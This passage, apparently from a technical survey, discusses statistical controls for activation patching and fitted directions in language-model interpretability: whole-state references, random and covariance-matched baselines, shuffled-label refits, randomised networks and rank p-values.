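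Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from the original paper. Its hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third activation carries the input to the output, so patching it should count as a success. Patching along the diagonal of the first two activations gives the same output, and this is the supposed illusion. Wu and colleagues show that the third activation also has a disconnected part, and calculate that removing this part leaves only 20% of the effect.

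The 20% comes from swapping along the remaining vector at its shortened length of about 0.45. At length 1, the same swap keeps 100% of the effect. For the illusory diagonal, the swap keeps 40% at the shortened length and 100% at length 1. Neither version of the test separates the good direction from the bad one in this network, so the objection still holds even though the 20% exaggerates it. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part of an MLP has hundreds of dimensions instead of one.

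Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from trained models. They prefer to count how often the answer changes, and they interpret a rate of about 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several heads share the name-order signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. In a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just return the source prompt's answer and probably wouldn't generalise. This criticism doesn't apply to the name-order experiment, which used held-out prompts.

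The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the "illusory" direction look like the natural one, and that the MLP could contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects cancel. They think such cancellation is unlikely because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP between communicating components, and because the effect persists with random weights. Their argument is persuasive against the claim that the MLP has learned to carry the signal. The effect of the patch is real in either case, and it shows that later layers would respond to such a signal from the MLP.

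### Patching the whole state as a reference

A fitted direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation, even where the component clearly matters. In the residual stream, the direction above reached 140.7%, against 123.6% for the full activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask how much of such an excess comes from the network and how much from the fitting. As a reference, they use ordinary activation patching at the same location, which involves no training and which they call whole-state patching.

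At some locations, the effect of whole-state patching is known in advance. A complete cut is a set of activations that every route from the input to the output must pass through. Tanyel and Ayvaz use two kinds:

- the residual stream at every position of one layer, if the two prompts have the same length and their positions correspond
- the readout, which is the last layer's output at the final position, just before the model converts it into logits

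After a complete cut, the output depends only on the copied activations and on things that are identical in both runs, such as the weights. If all the copied activations come from the source run, the model must produce the source run's output. The change in output then equals the total effect for every pair of prompts, so the mediated fraction is 100% by both denoising and noising.

Most patching experiments use smaller sets of activations, where copying the whole state can produce any fraction of the total effect. In Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, copying the activations at an adjective and a verb produced about 120% of the total effect on a sentiment task. The reference for a fitted direction in these experiments is therefore the measured effect of copying the whole state, not 100%.

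### How a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the change in the activation between the two prompts. Let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the rate at which the output rises along each coordinate, evaluated halfway between the two activations. For small changes,

effect of the whole state ≈ w·Δ

effect of direction d ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

The second formula multiplies the size of the swap, d·Δ, by the direction's influence on the output, w·d. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number. The same arithmetic applies to opposing paths, but opposition between directions may exist only because of how the researcher divided up the activation.

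Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The prompt changes only the first coordinate, and swapping that coordinate gives an effect of 1, the same as swapping the whole state. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w gives 1.207, and swapping along the direction perpendicular to it gives −0.207. The halfway direction scores higher, though it is no closer to the feature, because the swap also moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the prompt leaves unchanged.

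For one pair of prompts, the halfway direction always has the largest effect to this approximation. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, and θ is below 90°,

largest effect ÷ whole-state effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.5 at 60° and 3.4 at 80°. As θ approaches 90°, the whole-state effect approaches zero but the largest effect does not. This limit has the form of the subspace illusion, with Δ as the disconnected direction and w as the dormant one. The formula also holds for averages over many pairs if all the pairs share the same w and a suitably weighted average replaces Δ.

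The direction a method finds depends on its training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the source answer. This keeps falling as the source answer becomes more likely, even after the patch has reproduced the total effect, so training pushes the direction towards the maximum effect. An objective that penalises any distance from a target effect doesn't tend to overshoot in this way. The difference of means doesn't use the effect. If every pair changes the activation along the same line, patching along the difference of means has the same effect as patching the whole state, to first order.

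### Measurements at the readout

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They fitted single directions at the readout, where the whole state gives exactly 100%. Most of their test sets contain every pair in both orders, so the percentages are averages of the denoising and noising fractions.

The direction fitted with cross-entropy had a mediated fraction significantly above 100% in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. They also searched directly for the direction with the largest effect, and its fraction exceeded 100% in 1,124 combinations. In those 1,124, the median fraction for cross-entropy ranged from 164% to 300% across models. They then changed only the objective, starting from the same random directions. Training towards each pair's total effect gave fractions a median of 3 percentage points from 100%. Training towards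 the source run's full distribution over next tokens gave medians between 91% and 106%. So the choice of objective can triple the mediated fraction of a direction at the same location.

The angle between the change in activation and the output gradient also predicted how far a direction's effect could exceed 100%. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 330%. Predictions of the largest measured effect had a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. The excess also grew with model size within the three families tested. The results differed on a few tasks. In the indirect-object task with 20 possible names, no single direction reached 100%, but subspaces of 16 or more dimensions exceeded it.

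A more favourable explanation is that the fitted direction isolates the feature, while the whole state also carries something that works against it. For example, some of the grammatical-number pairs changed the noun as well as its number, as in "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs in which only the number changed. The direction still exceeded 100% in all 84 combinations of model and task, with medians of 120% to 214%. Changing only the noun had an average effect of zero. The difference in nouns therefore does not explain the excess, though some other feature of plural nouns could still be involved.

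Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the excess either. On held-out templates for the two-name version of the indirect-object task, the fitted direction's mediated fraction exceeded 100% in all 13 cases. Held-out tests detect directions that work only on the training examples, but this excess comes from a geometry that new examples often share. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction.

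### Measurements inside the network

At earlier layers, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared each fitted direction with whole-state patching at the same layer and position. In six models with up to about one billion parameters, cross-entropy gave a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. The median difference at these locations was 14% of the total effect.

At 4,300 locations, the direction had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Each location was also patched together with one other part of the same layer, and any extra effect it added was counted, which made the comparison harder to pass. The median fitted effect at these locations was only 4% of the total effect, but one in ten was above 43%.

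Much of the excess depends on changes in later attention weights. The patched activation can make later heads attend more to its position, even when copying the whole state would not. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches while holding all later attention weights at their values from the base run. This removed 58% of the summed excess, but only 10% of the summed whole-state effect.

The training target also mattered. A direction trained towards the total effect was still too strong at most locations, because no single location carries the whole effect. A direction trained towards the location's own whole-state effect came close to matching it. The difference of means, which requires no training, also came close. This agreement is not evidence that a direction represents the feature, because many directions usually have the same effect as the whole state, and a method trained to match that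 effect can find one of them.

### What this changes in published results

CausalGym is a benchmark that uses 29 grammatical tasks to rank methods for finding directions. The published DAS scores are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code had swapped the token positions of the base and source prompts, which affected 19 tasks. After they corrected this, the scores for difference of means rose to about the level of whole-state patching, while DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19 tasks at the five model sizes they re-ran. The ranking therefore favours the method that trains for a large effect, which is not necessarily the method that best locates the feature.

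In another study, researchers patched a fitted sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b at every position of a layer, which is a complete cut, and measured a mediated fraction of 109.8%. A re-run gave 114.7%, with an interval of 85.0% to 137.4%. The interval includes 100%, so the published score is compatible with no excess.

### Reporting a fitted effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any fitted direction:

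1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same location, alone and in combination with one other part of the layer. Take the larger contribution as the reference, with its confidence interval.
2. Divide the fitted effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio is above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction, not to the location's role in the network.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not treat the fitted effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

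They also recommend remeasuring the fitted effect with attention held fixed. The table shows results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. The first five rows use a film review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", paired with one containing "vile" and "hated". The last row uses a sentence about a vaccination. All values are percentages of the total effect.

| Location | Whole-state reference | Fitted direction | Fitted, attention fixed |
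|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 50% | 31% | 30% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 54% | 53% | 44% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 10% | 86% | 9% |
| Readout | 100% | 298% | 298% |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0% | 49% | 43% |

The reference shows that "cherished" at layer 10 carries only about a tenth of the total effect, although the fitted direction alone makes it look like the most important location before the readout. This check takes at most five patched runs per pair, so there is little reason to omit it.

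The reference compares only effect sizes, so it cannot show whether a direction represents the feature. The illusory diagonal in the toy network would pass because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state, while the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated would show an excess. The reference can also miss effects that need three or more parts of a layer to change together. The experiments covered only models without instruction tuning, and those inside the network used mostly small models.

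### Flexible maps and random networks

DAS can only rotate the activation's coordinates before swapping some of them. Other methods learn a nonlinear map between the activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. Researchers then treat the network as an implementation of the algorithm if swapping the mapped variables produces the answers the algorithm predicts. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Sutter and colleagues (2025) show this criterion to be vacuous when the map is unrestricted. A sufficiently flexible map can compute the answer itself if the activations still distinguish the inputs. An untrained network can meet that condition, so a perfect score would not show that training had produced the algorithm.

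Restricting the map to linear functions reduces this freedom but doesn't eliminate it. Sutter and colleagues observed that swaps through a linear map sometimes gave the right answer more often than the network did, and suggested that the map itself may learn the task. CausalGym likewise reports that DAS produced effects in a newly initialised model. The random-MLP experiment is a milder case, because only one component was untrained and the rest of GPT-2 still computed the name-order signal.

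### Why the controls need fitting too

Random directions are far too weak a control for a fitted direction. To first order, the average effect of a random direction in D dimensions is 1/D of the whole-state effect, or about 0.13% in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small. A direction that DAS has optimised over hundreds of pairs should easily exceed that fraction whether or not it represents the claimed feature, so outperforming random directions mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

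To make a fair control, the researcher repeats the optimisation at the same location, with the same number of dimensions, objective, amount of data and training steps, and tests the result on the same kind of held-out prompts. Only the property under test should be missing. The researcher can remove it by giving the component random weights, if the claim is about what the component has learned, or by shuffling the labels before fitting, if the claim is about a feature. If the effect is equally large without the property, as it was in the random MLP, the original fraction is no evidence for that property.

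Whole-state patching cannot replace a comparison with fitted controls. It measures how much of the effect passes through a location but not which feature carries it, and a direction can have a smaller mediated fraction than the whole state while representing a feature other than the intended one. Fitted controls take more compute because each needs its own training run, and a single run gives only one value from the distribution that the real fraction must exceed.

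## Building a null baseline

Most controls differ from the real mediator in more than the property that the researcher claims for it. A random direction, for example, is also not fitted and does not reflect the natural variation in the activations, so any of these differences could explain its low score. Researchers can choose from several kinds of control, each of which removes different properties and so tests a different claim.

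### Unscaled random directions

A researcher draws a uniformly random direction, r, by sampling D numbers from a standard normal distribution, one per dimension, and dividing the vector by its length. Swapping the activation's coordinate along r tests whether an arbitrary coordinate at that location would mediate the effect. The prompts, the location and the number of swapped coordinates stay the same.

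The test is weak because the swap barely changes the activation. If Δ is the difference between the activations on the two prompts, the swap moves the activation by (r·Δ)r. The squared coordinates of Δ along any D perpendicular directions add up to |Δ|², and a random direction favours none of them, so

average of (r·Δ)² = |Δ|² ÷ D

The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so a random direction captures on average 1/3,584 of the squared distance between the two prompts' activations. Swapping along that direction typically moves the activation by 1/√3,584, or about 1.7%, of the distance between them.

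To first order, the average effect on the output is 1/D of the whole-state effect, or 0.03% here, but individual draws vary by more than this. If the change in activation and the output gradient are 80° apart, close to the median that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured at the readout for two-answer tasks, the standard deviation across draws is about 0.16% of the whole-state effect. The best of 1,000 draws would then reach roughly 1%.

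A direction that mediates 2% of the effect would beat almost every random direction, even if it only followed some large but irrelevant variation in the activations. Random subspaces help little because k of the D activation dimensions capture only k/D of the squared difference on average, so it would take 358 dimensions to capture a tenth of that difference.

### Random pushes of the same size

A fairer control moves the activation along the random direction r by the same distance as the real swap moves it along the real direction d. It adds |d·Δ|r instead of (r·Δ)r. In a swap, d and r both already have length 1, so matching their lengths changes nothing. In steering, the researcher adds a vector of chosen length, so the random vector only needs to have that same length.

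This control tests whether any push of that size would have the same effect. To first order, its effect averages zero, and its typical size relative to the real swap is

1 ÷ (√D × |cos φ|)

where φ is the angle between d and the output gradient. With 3,584 dimensions and a cosine of 0.1, this is 17%, so the control can compete with a weak mediator.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses a random vector of matched length as a baseline in a steering experiment. The task is to complete patterns of three arbitrary words. Under the ABA rule the third word repeats the first, and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, is about 99% accurate after ten examples. Without examples, it follows the ABA rule 1% of the time and the ABB rule 11%. To steer the model, Wessel summed the average outputs of 29 heads on ten-example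 prompts, multiplied the sum by 25, and added the result to the residual stream on prompts without examples.

| Vector added | ABA accuracy | ABB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11% |
| Summed head outputs | 86% | 88.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

The result rules out the possibility that any large push produces the right word. But the random vector itself cut ABB accuracy from 11% to 0.5%. A large random push can move an activation to a region that no prompt reaches, where it damages the computation, and such damage is unlikely to improve accuracy. The control is a stricter test when the outcome is the difference between two logits, because a random push can shift that difference toward either answer.

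### Directions that follow the natural variation

Activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and a fitted direction usually lies where they vary a lot. Covariance-matched controls have this property too. Let Σ be the matrix that averages the products of every pair of coordinates of Δ over many prompt pairs, and let g be a vector of standard normal numbers. The control is

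r = Σ^½ g ÷ |Σ^½ g|

A simpler way to sample from the same distribution is to multiply each observed Δ by its own random normal number, add up the products, and scale the sum to length 1.

How much such a direction captures depends on the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the average squared differences along its principal components. Let

P = (sum of the eigenvalues)² ÷ (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

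P is an effective number of dimensions, equal to D if the differences are equally large in every direction and 1 if they all lie along one line. A covariance-matched direction captures roughly 1/P of the squared difference. If P were 50, the swap would typically move the activation by about 14% of the distance between the prompts' activations, compared with 1.7% for an unmatched direction in Qwen2.5-7B.

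These controls match the real direction only on average. To match it exactly, the researcher can use the spectrum of Σ, meaning its full set of eigenvalues. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the principal components, and let c_k = d·v_k be the real direction's coordinate along each one. Flipping the sign of each coordinate at random gives

r = ±c₁v₁ ± c₂v₂ ± … ± c_D v_D

This direction has length 1, and the average squared displacement along it is the sum of c_k²λ_k, where λ_k are the eigenvalues. Squaring removes the signs, so this equals the value for d.

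Both constructions test whether the effect is specific to d or shared by other directions along which the activations vary by a similar amount. In Shih and colleagues' study of stated authority, the strongest of eight covariance-matched controls closed 4% of the gap, compared with 57% for the fitted directions.

The control can be too weak if the researcher computes Σ from ordinary activations instead of from the differences within prompt pairs. Σ then mostly reflects whatever varies across prompts, such as topic. The two prompts in a pair share a topic, so swapping a coordinate that encodes topic changes nothing.

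Using differences creates the opposite problem, because the differences contain the feature. If changing the prompt always moves the activation the same way, the first principal component is nearly the real direction, and many covariance-matched controls will partly align with it. Sign-flipping fails completely when d lies almost entirely along v₁, because it returns approximately d or −d, and swapping along either gives the same result. Subtracting the component along d from Σ^½ g before scaling ensures that the control differs from d, but the control may still carry the feature if the feature occupies several dimensions.

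### Refitting on shuffled labels

Researchers usually check that a fitted direction depends on the labelled feature by shuffling the labels. They keep the activations, randomly reassign the labels (such as "high authority" and "low authority"), and refit the direction with the same procedure. They then repeat the original test on correctly labelled held-out pairs, using the new direction in place of the original. The sample, fitting method and natural variation stay the same, but the labels used for fitting no longer identify the feature.

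Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this control for steering in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They asked models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct, and took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong proposals. Adding this direction at three quarters of the model's depth raised the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" by 2.39 per standard deviation. Directions fitted to shuffled labels gave 0.0018, and random directions gave 0.0001.

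Individual shuffled directions can have large effects even when their average effect is near zero. A direction fitted to random labels is as likely to point towards "Yes" as towards "No", so large effects of opposite sign can cancel. Comparing 2.39 with the full range of shuffled results would show whether any shuffled direction has an effect that large. Swaps don't have this cancellation problem, because reversing the direction leaves a swap unchanged.

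For a difference of means, shuffling the labels is a form of covariance matching. The difference between the means of two randomly chosen groups is a sum of activations with random weights, which is essentially what the simple recipe for a covariance-matched direction produces from ordinary activations. Shuffled directions can therefore contain part of the real direction, just as covariance-matched ones can. If the true difference between the classes accounts for 20% of the variance in the activations, then on average about 20% of a shuffled direction's squared length lies along that difference. A larger sample doesn't reduce this share, because the chance imbalance between the groups shrinks at the same rate as the remaining noise. Placing equal numbers of truly high and truly low examples in each shuffled group removes the imbalance.

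Shuffled labels can give a trained method such as DAS contradictory targets. If training then finds no effective direction, the control not only lacks the feature but has also failed to optimise. Training the control on a different but real distinction within the same prompts keeps the targets consistent.

When directions fitted on shuffled labels do as well as the one fitted on the real labels, the effect may still be genuine, but the labels do not explain it. In a second experiment by Shih and colleagues, two-dimensional subspaces refitted on shuffled labels matched or beat the original subspace in all 99 draws.

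### Rotations within a fitted subspace

Suppose a researcher fits a subspace of four directions and claims that the first two are the important ones. Random directions from inside this subspace are a better control than random directions from the whole activation space, because all four directions came from the same fitting. If the fitted directions are the columns of a matrix U, and R is a random rotation in four dimensions, the columns of UR are four new perpendicular directions with the same span. The researcher then swaps activations along the first two of these.

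A random direction within a k-dimensional span captures on average 1/k of the squared difference that lies in the span. For k = 4 that is a quarter, so comparing against such a direction is a far stricter test than comparing against a random direction in 3,584 dimensions.

Rotation can't test the subspace as a whole. Swapping all k coordinates moves the activation by UUᵀΔ, and since RRᵀ is the identity,

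(UR)(UR)ᵀ = URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ

Swapping all the coordinates gives the same result in every rotated basis, because the rotated bases all span the same subspace. If the first two directions mediate no more of the effect than their rotated counterparts, the subspace may still mediate the effect, but the researcher has no reason to single out those two directions. Even if they do mediate more, that is not evidence that the subspace represents the claimed feature.

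### Random heads, neurons and circuits

If the mediator is a set of heads, the natural control is a random set of the same size. Wessel saved the outputs of 16 of Gemma's 208 heads on prompts with ten examples and inserted them into runs on prompts with no examples. Accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 1% to 56%, a denoising fraction of about 56%. Patching 16 random heads gave an accuracy of 0.5%. On prompts with one example, patching a larger set of important heads raised accuracy from 16.5% to 87.5%, while patching an equal number of random heads lowered it to 9%.

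The random heads came from outside the set that had already shown significant effects, so their low score was partly guaranteed. If the heads' effects simply added up, 16 heads drawn from all 208 would average 7.7% of the combined effect, and 16 drawn only from the insignificant heads would average less. In Llama 3.1-8B with one example, random heads still raised ABA accuracy from 59.5% to 66.5%, while the important heads raised it to 94.5%. With 200 prompts, a seven-point difference could be mostly noise, and only repeated draws of random heads could show how much their effect normally varies.

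The number of components is also a poor measure of how much a patch changes. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) prompted Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick a number between 1 and 30. Increasing one neuron's activation before the answer changed it from 17 to 15, and they traced this effect to a head in layer 33 that reads the altered state. When they replaced this head's output in the edited run with its output from a partly restored run, the logit difference between the second digits, 7 and 5, moved by 0.153 and the answer returned to 17. Replacing a control head's output moved the difference by less than 0.0001. But the control head's output had changed only 4.4% as much, so Huang and Liu say the comparison doesn't settle whether the effect would be specific to the layer 33 head if the patches were equal in size. If effects grew in proportion to patch size, a control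 patch of equal size would still have only about 1% of the main head's effect, though nobody has tested this.

The other 31 heads in the layer happened to be a better-matched baseline. Their joint output had changed by almost exactly as much as the main head's (1.733 against 1.739), but replacing it moved the logit difference by only 0.034, less than a quarter of the main head's effect. Both replacements restored 17 answers, so counting changed answers would not have revealed this difference.

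A control neuron should also match what the selected neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector, so a nearly inactive control adds little even if its vector is just as long. When the model chose a number between 1 and 40, setting the selected neuron to zero increased the share of sampled answers equal to 17 from 2% to 77%. None of 100 random neurons with matched vector lengths raised the model's scored probability of 17 by more than 0.003. For a stricter comparison, Huang and Liu chose a neuron and a dose that matched the actual addition to the stream. On the main set of prompts, this control changed the log odds between two answers by 0.060 on average, compared with 0.636 for the selected neuron. The selected neuron's effect is still about ten times larger, but the control's effect is no longer negligible.

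To test a whole circuit, the researcher can draw random sets with the same number of components or connections, replace everything outside each set, and compare their faithfulness scores with the circuit's. A random set of connections often contains no complete route from input to output, so it scores poorly even if the real circuit is unremarkable. The researcher should therefore draw only sets that contain such routes and match the circuit's number of components in each layer. Large random sets may score well because they preserve much of the network.

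Even well-matched random sets are a weak baseline for heads or circuits that researchers found by searching for a large effect. For a strict control, researchers repeat the search in a setting without the claimed mechanism and use the best result as the baseline. Refitting is the equivalent control for directions.

### Activations from unrelated prompts

A patch's effect can also be independent of the content of the activation it inserts. To check, the researcher patches the same component and position with an activation saved from an unrelated prompt.

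*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) uses prompts that redefine familiar words, for example by stating that "small" means "big". The model must then prefer "big" to the familiar synonym "tiny". Wang paired each prompt with one that defines a neutral word as "big", which was easier for the models. Copying the residual stream from the easier prompt into the harder one at three positions (the defined word, its new meaning and the later question) gave a normalised recovery of 0.92 to 1.06 across five small models. When the activations came from a prompt with a different definition, the average recovery ranged from −0.58 to −4.16.

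Wang also replaced only the activation at the new meaning and kept the other two patches matched. Recovery fell in all 142 item-model combinations. The effect therefore depends on what the activation contains, and a patch from an arbitrary prompt does not reproduce it.

The negative scores complicate the interpretation of the gap. A score of zero would mean that the patch had no effect, but these patches lowered the right answer's logit by 7.6 to 16.9. Wang notes that an unrelated prompt usually also has a different target word, so the control may insert a competing answer as well as remove the right context. To test whether the activation ties "big" to the particular definition, the researcher would need an unrelated prompt that also has "big" as its target.

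Wessel changed only the words in the replacement prompts and kept the rule the same, so any remaining effect had to come from information that does not depend on the words. When Wessel patched only the heads that carry the rule into ABA prompts without examples, accuracy in Gemma reached 31% with matching words and 23% with different ones. In Llama it was 35.5% and 38.5%. The effect appears not to depend on the words in Llama, but partly depends on them in Gemma. Wessel's claim is that the heads carry an abstract rule, so a control that reproduces the result supports it.

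### Copying a run onto itself

The simplest check is to insert an activation back into the run it came from. The output should stay the same except for rounding error, and the mediated fraction should be zero for every prompt. If the output changes, the code has a bug, such as writing to the wrong layer or altering the values while saving them. Huang and Liu confirmed that these self-copies reproduced the original run. They also copied from the other run all the saved state that their edit could have affected, and this reproduced that run exactly, as a complete cut should.

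A self-copy provides no evidence about mechanism, and it can't detect every fault. It would not have revealed the swapped token positions in the CausalGym code, because the positions coincide when both prompts are the same. Copying a complete cut between two different prompts can reveal such errors.

### Randomised networks

A claim that training produced a mechanism should be tested by repeating the whole analysis with the same architecture and prompts, but with random weights in place of the learned ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain locations that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of locations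 tested.

The paper randomises all the weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, then runs it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averages its activations over each sentence. Activations at several layers correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual significance threshold. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The correlations are easy to rule out because the standard correction for multiple comparisons removes them. It is harder to rule out results that far exceed chance but don't exceed what a randomised network would give.

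The proposed test for these cases has four steps:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Create many randomised versions of the network.
3. Run the complete method on each one, including any fitting or search.
4. Compare the real score with the scores from the randomised networks.

*The Dead Salmons* credits Shi and colleagues (2024), who tested proposed circuits, with the closest existing version of this practice. Its own experiments apply the test to probes, using 100 randomised networks each time. Sentiment probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but not significantly better than probes on the randomised networks at any layer. A randomised network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can probably learn to recognise words such as "awful" even when the network is untrained. Probes for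 parts of speech did significantly better on the trained network only in the middle layers.

The third experiment used a probe on Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers randomised only the transformer blocks and kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and still explained about 38% after passing through the random blocks. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better. Most of the probe's success therefore came from the embeddings. Keeping them in the baseline isolates what the later layers added, whereas comparison with a fully randomised network would have combined the two contributions.

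#### Randomisation and mediated fractions

A fully randomised network is harder to use as a baseline for a mediated fraction than for a probe, because randomising everything usually destroys the behaviour and leaves almost no total effect to divide by. This happened with the untrained GPT-2 of Vig and colleagues. The researcher can instead compare indirect effects directly, or randomise only the part that contains the mediator, much as Makelov and colleagues did with their random MLP, so that the rest of the network can still produce the behaviour.

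*The Dead Salmons* also lists random rotations of the activations and partly trained networks as possible baselines. A rotation preserves every distance and angle between activations, so a linear probe refitted without constraints does as well on the rotated activations as on the originals. Rotation does matter for patching, because the rotated activations no longer match the later weights.

A partly trained network may already have a way of producing answers, so it is not necessarily a blank baseline. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. After 1,000 steps, it had memorised its training examples but could not solve new ones, and heads with high patching scores were scattered across all the layers. After 100,000 steps, it had learned the general rule, and the high scores were concentrated in the early and late layers. Because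 the earlier network also mediated its answers, though by other means, comparing the two networks tests whether a pattern of scores is specific to the general solution, not whether the heads matter.

#### Why passing is a low bar

*The Dead Salmons* recommends testing against randomised networks but describes this as "a low bar". Beating a random network shows that an explanation fits better than it would without training, but other explanations may also fit.

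The paper's example is a tiny network with two internal nodes, A and B, that both copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher tests a circuit by setting the nodes outside it to 0, the circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, as do the circuit containing only B and the circuit containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates. Because the nodes are interchangeable, more prompts, more precise estimates or more random networks would not help the researcher choose between them.

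A different intervention rules out the circuit with only B. With the input at 0, the researcher sets A to 1. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. The interventions to try are obvious in this network but hard to find in a large one, where backup routes may become active only in some contexts.

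The same argument applies to the other controls. A direction may beat its shuffled versions and still be one of several that carry the same feature. When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, the paper therefore recommends that researchers report all of them. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

### Matching the control to the claim

| Claim | Control that could refute it | Result that would count against the claim |
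|---|---|---|
| The code changes only the intended activation | Self-copy | The output changes |
| The direction does better than an arbitrary coordinate | Unscaled random directions | Similar fractions |
| The effect depends on the direction of the push, not just its size | Random directions with the same displacement | Similar effects |
| The effect is specific among directions with similar natural variation | Covariance- or spectrum-matched directions | Similar fractions |
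| The effect depends on the labelled feature | Directions refitted on shuffled labels | Similar fractions on correctly labelled pairs |
| Particular directions within a fitted subspace matter most | Rotations within the subspace | Equal numbers of rotated directions do as well |
| These heads matter more than others | Random heads matched for number, layer and size of change | Similar fractions |
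| The circuit is better than others of its size | Random connected circuits, or a repeated search | Similar faithfulness |
| The activation carries information about this prompt | An activation from an unrelated prompt with the same answer | The patch still works |
| Training gave the component its role | The same component with random weights, refitted if necessary | Similar indirect effects |

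## Testing a fraction against its null

Once researchers have chosen a control, they need a rule for deciding whether the mediator's fraction is unusually high. They can base it on the null distribution, which describes how much the fraction would vary with another mediator. The confidence interval can't provide this rule because it describes variation across samples of prompts.

Suppose a head mediates 12% of an effect, with a 95% interval of 11% to 13%, and 40 of 99 random heads mediate at least as much. The head almost certainly has an effect on prompts of this kind, but it ranks near the middle of the random heads. Ten times as many prompts would shrink the interval to about a third of its width but leave the rank roughly the same. Conversely, a fraction of 50% with an interval of 30% to 70% is poorly measured but clearly unusual if no random head exceeds 5%.

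Irrelevant components can score surprisingly high. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), a patching study that fixed its pass criteria before collecting each stage's data, found that a random set of three heads had a patching ratio of about 0.4 in absolute value. Its search for a small circuit then failed the permutation test (p = 0.19).

### The rank p-value

Let m be the number of controls and b the number whose fraction equals or exceeds the target's. The rank p-value is

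p = (1 + b) ÷ (1 + m)

If the target is no different from the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so the formula gives the probability that it would rank at least as high as it did. For the head that mediates 12%, p is 41 ÷ 100, or 0.41.

The smallest possible p-value with m controls is 1 ÷ (1 + m), which is 0.01 with 99 controls, 0.05 with 19 and 0.11 with 8. With eight covariance-matched controls, Shih and colleagues couldn't have obtained a significant result at the 5% level, however far the fitted directions outscored the controls. *PRISM* (2026), a steering study of models that call external tools, uses three random vectors of matched length, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, and describes them as "not a calibrated random-direction significance test".

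Sometimes there are too few possible controls to produce a small p-value. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tests whether directions that change a model's behaviour are more similar to one another than to directions that change its self-reports. There are only 21 ways to assign the labels, so p can't fall below 0.048. A second test has only three possible groupings, so its minimum p-value is one third. Every model reached the minimum in both tests, so the paper relies on the size and consistency of the separation.

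Adding controls doesn't always increase a test's power, as the title of *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) suggests. A target that beats all 19 of its controls has p = 0.05. With 20 to 38 controls, it is harder to reach the 5% level because the target must still beat every control. With 39, it can lose to one and still reach that level. Numbers of controls such as 19, 39 and 99 let the test use the full 5% false positive rate.

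A common mistake is to leave out the two ones and report b ÷ m. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives. With 20 controls, b ÷ m is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, which happens for an irrelevant target with probability 2 ÷ 21, or 9.5%. The error matters most when researchers run many tests. In the paper's genetics example, 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes would give about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene had an effect, and these would survive any correction for multiple testing.

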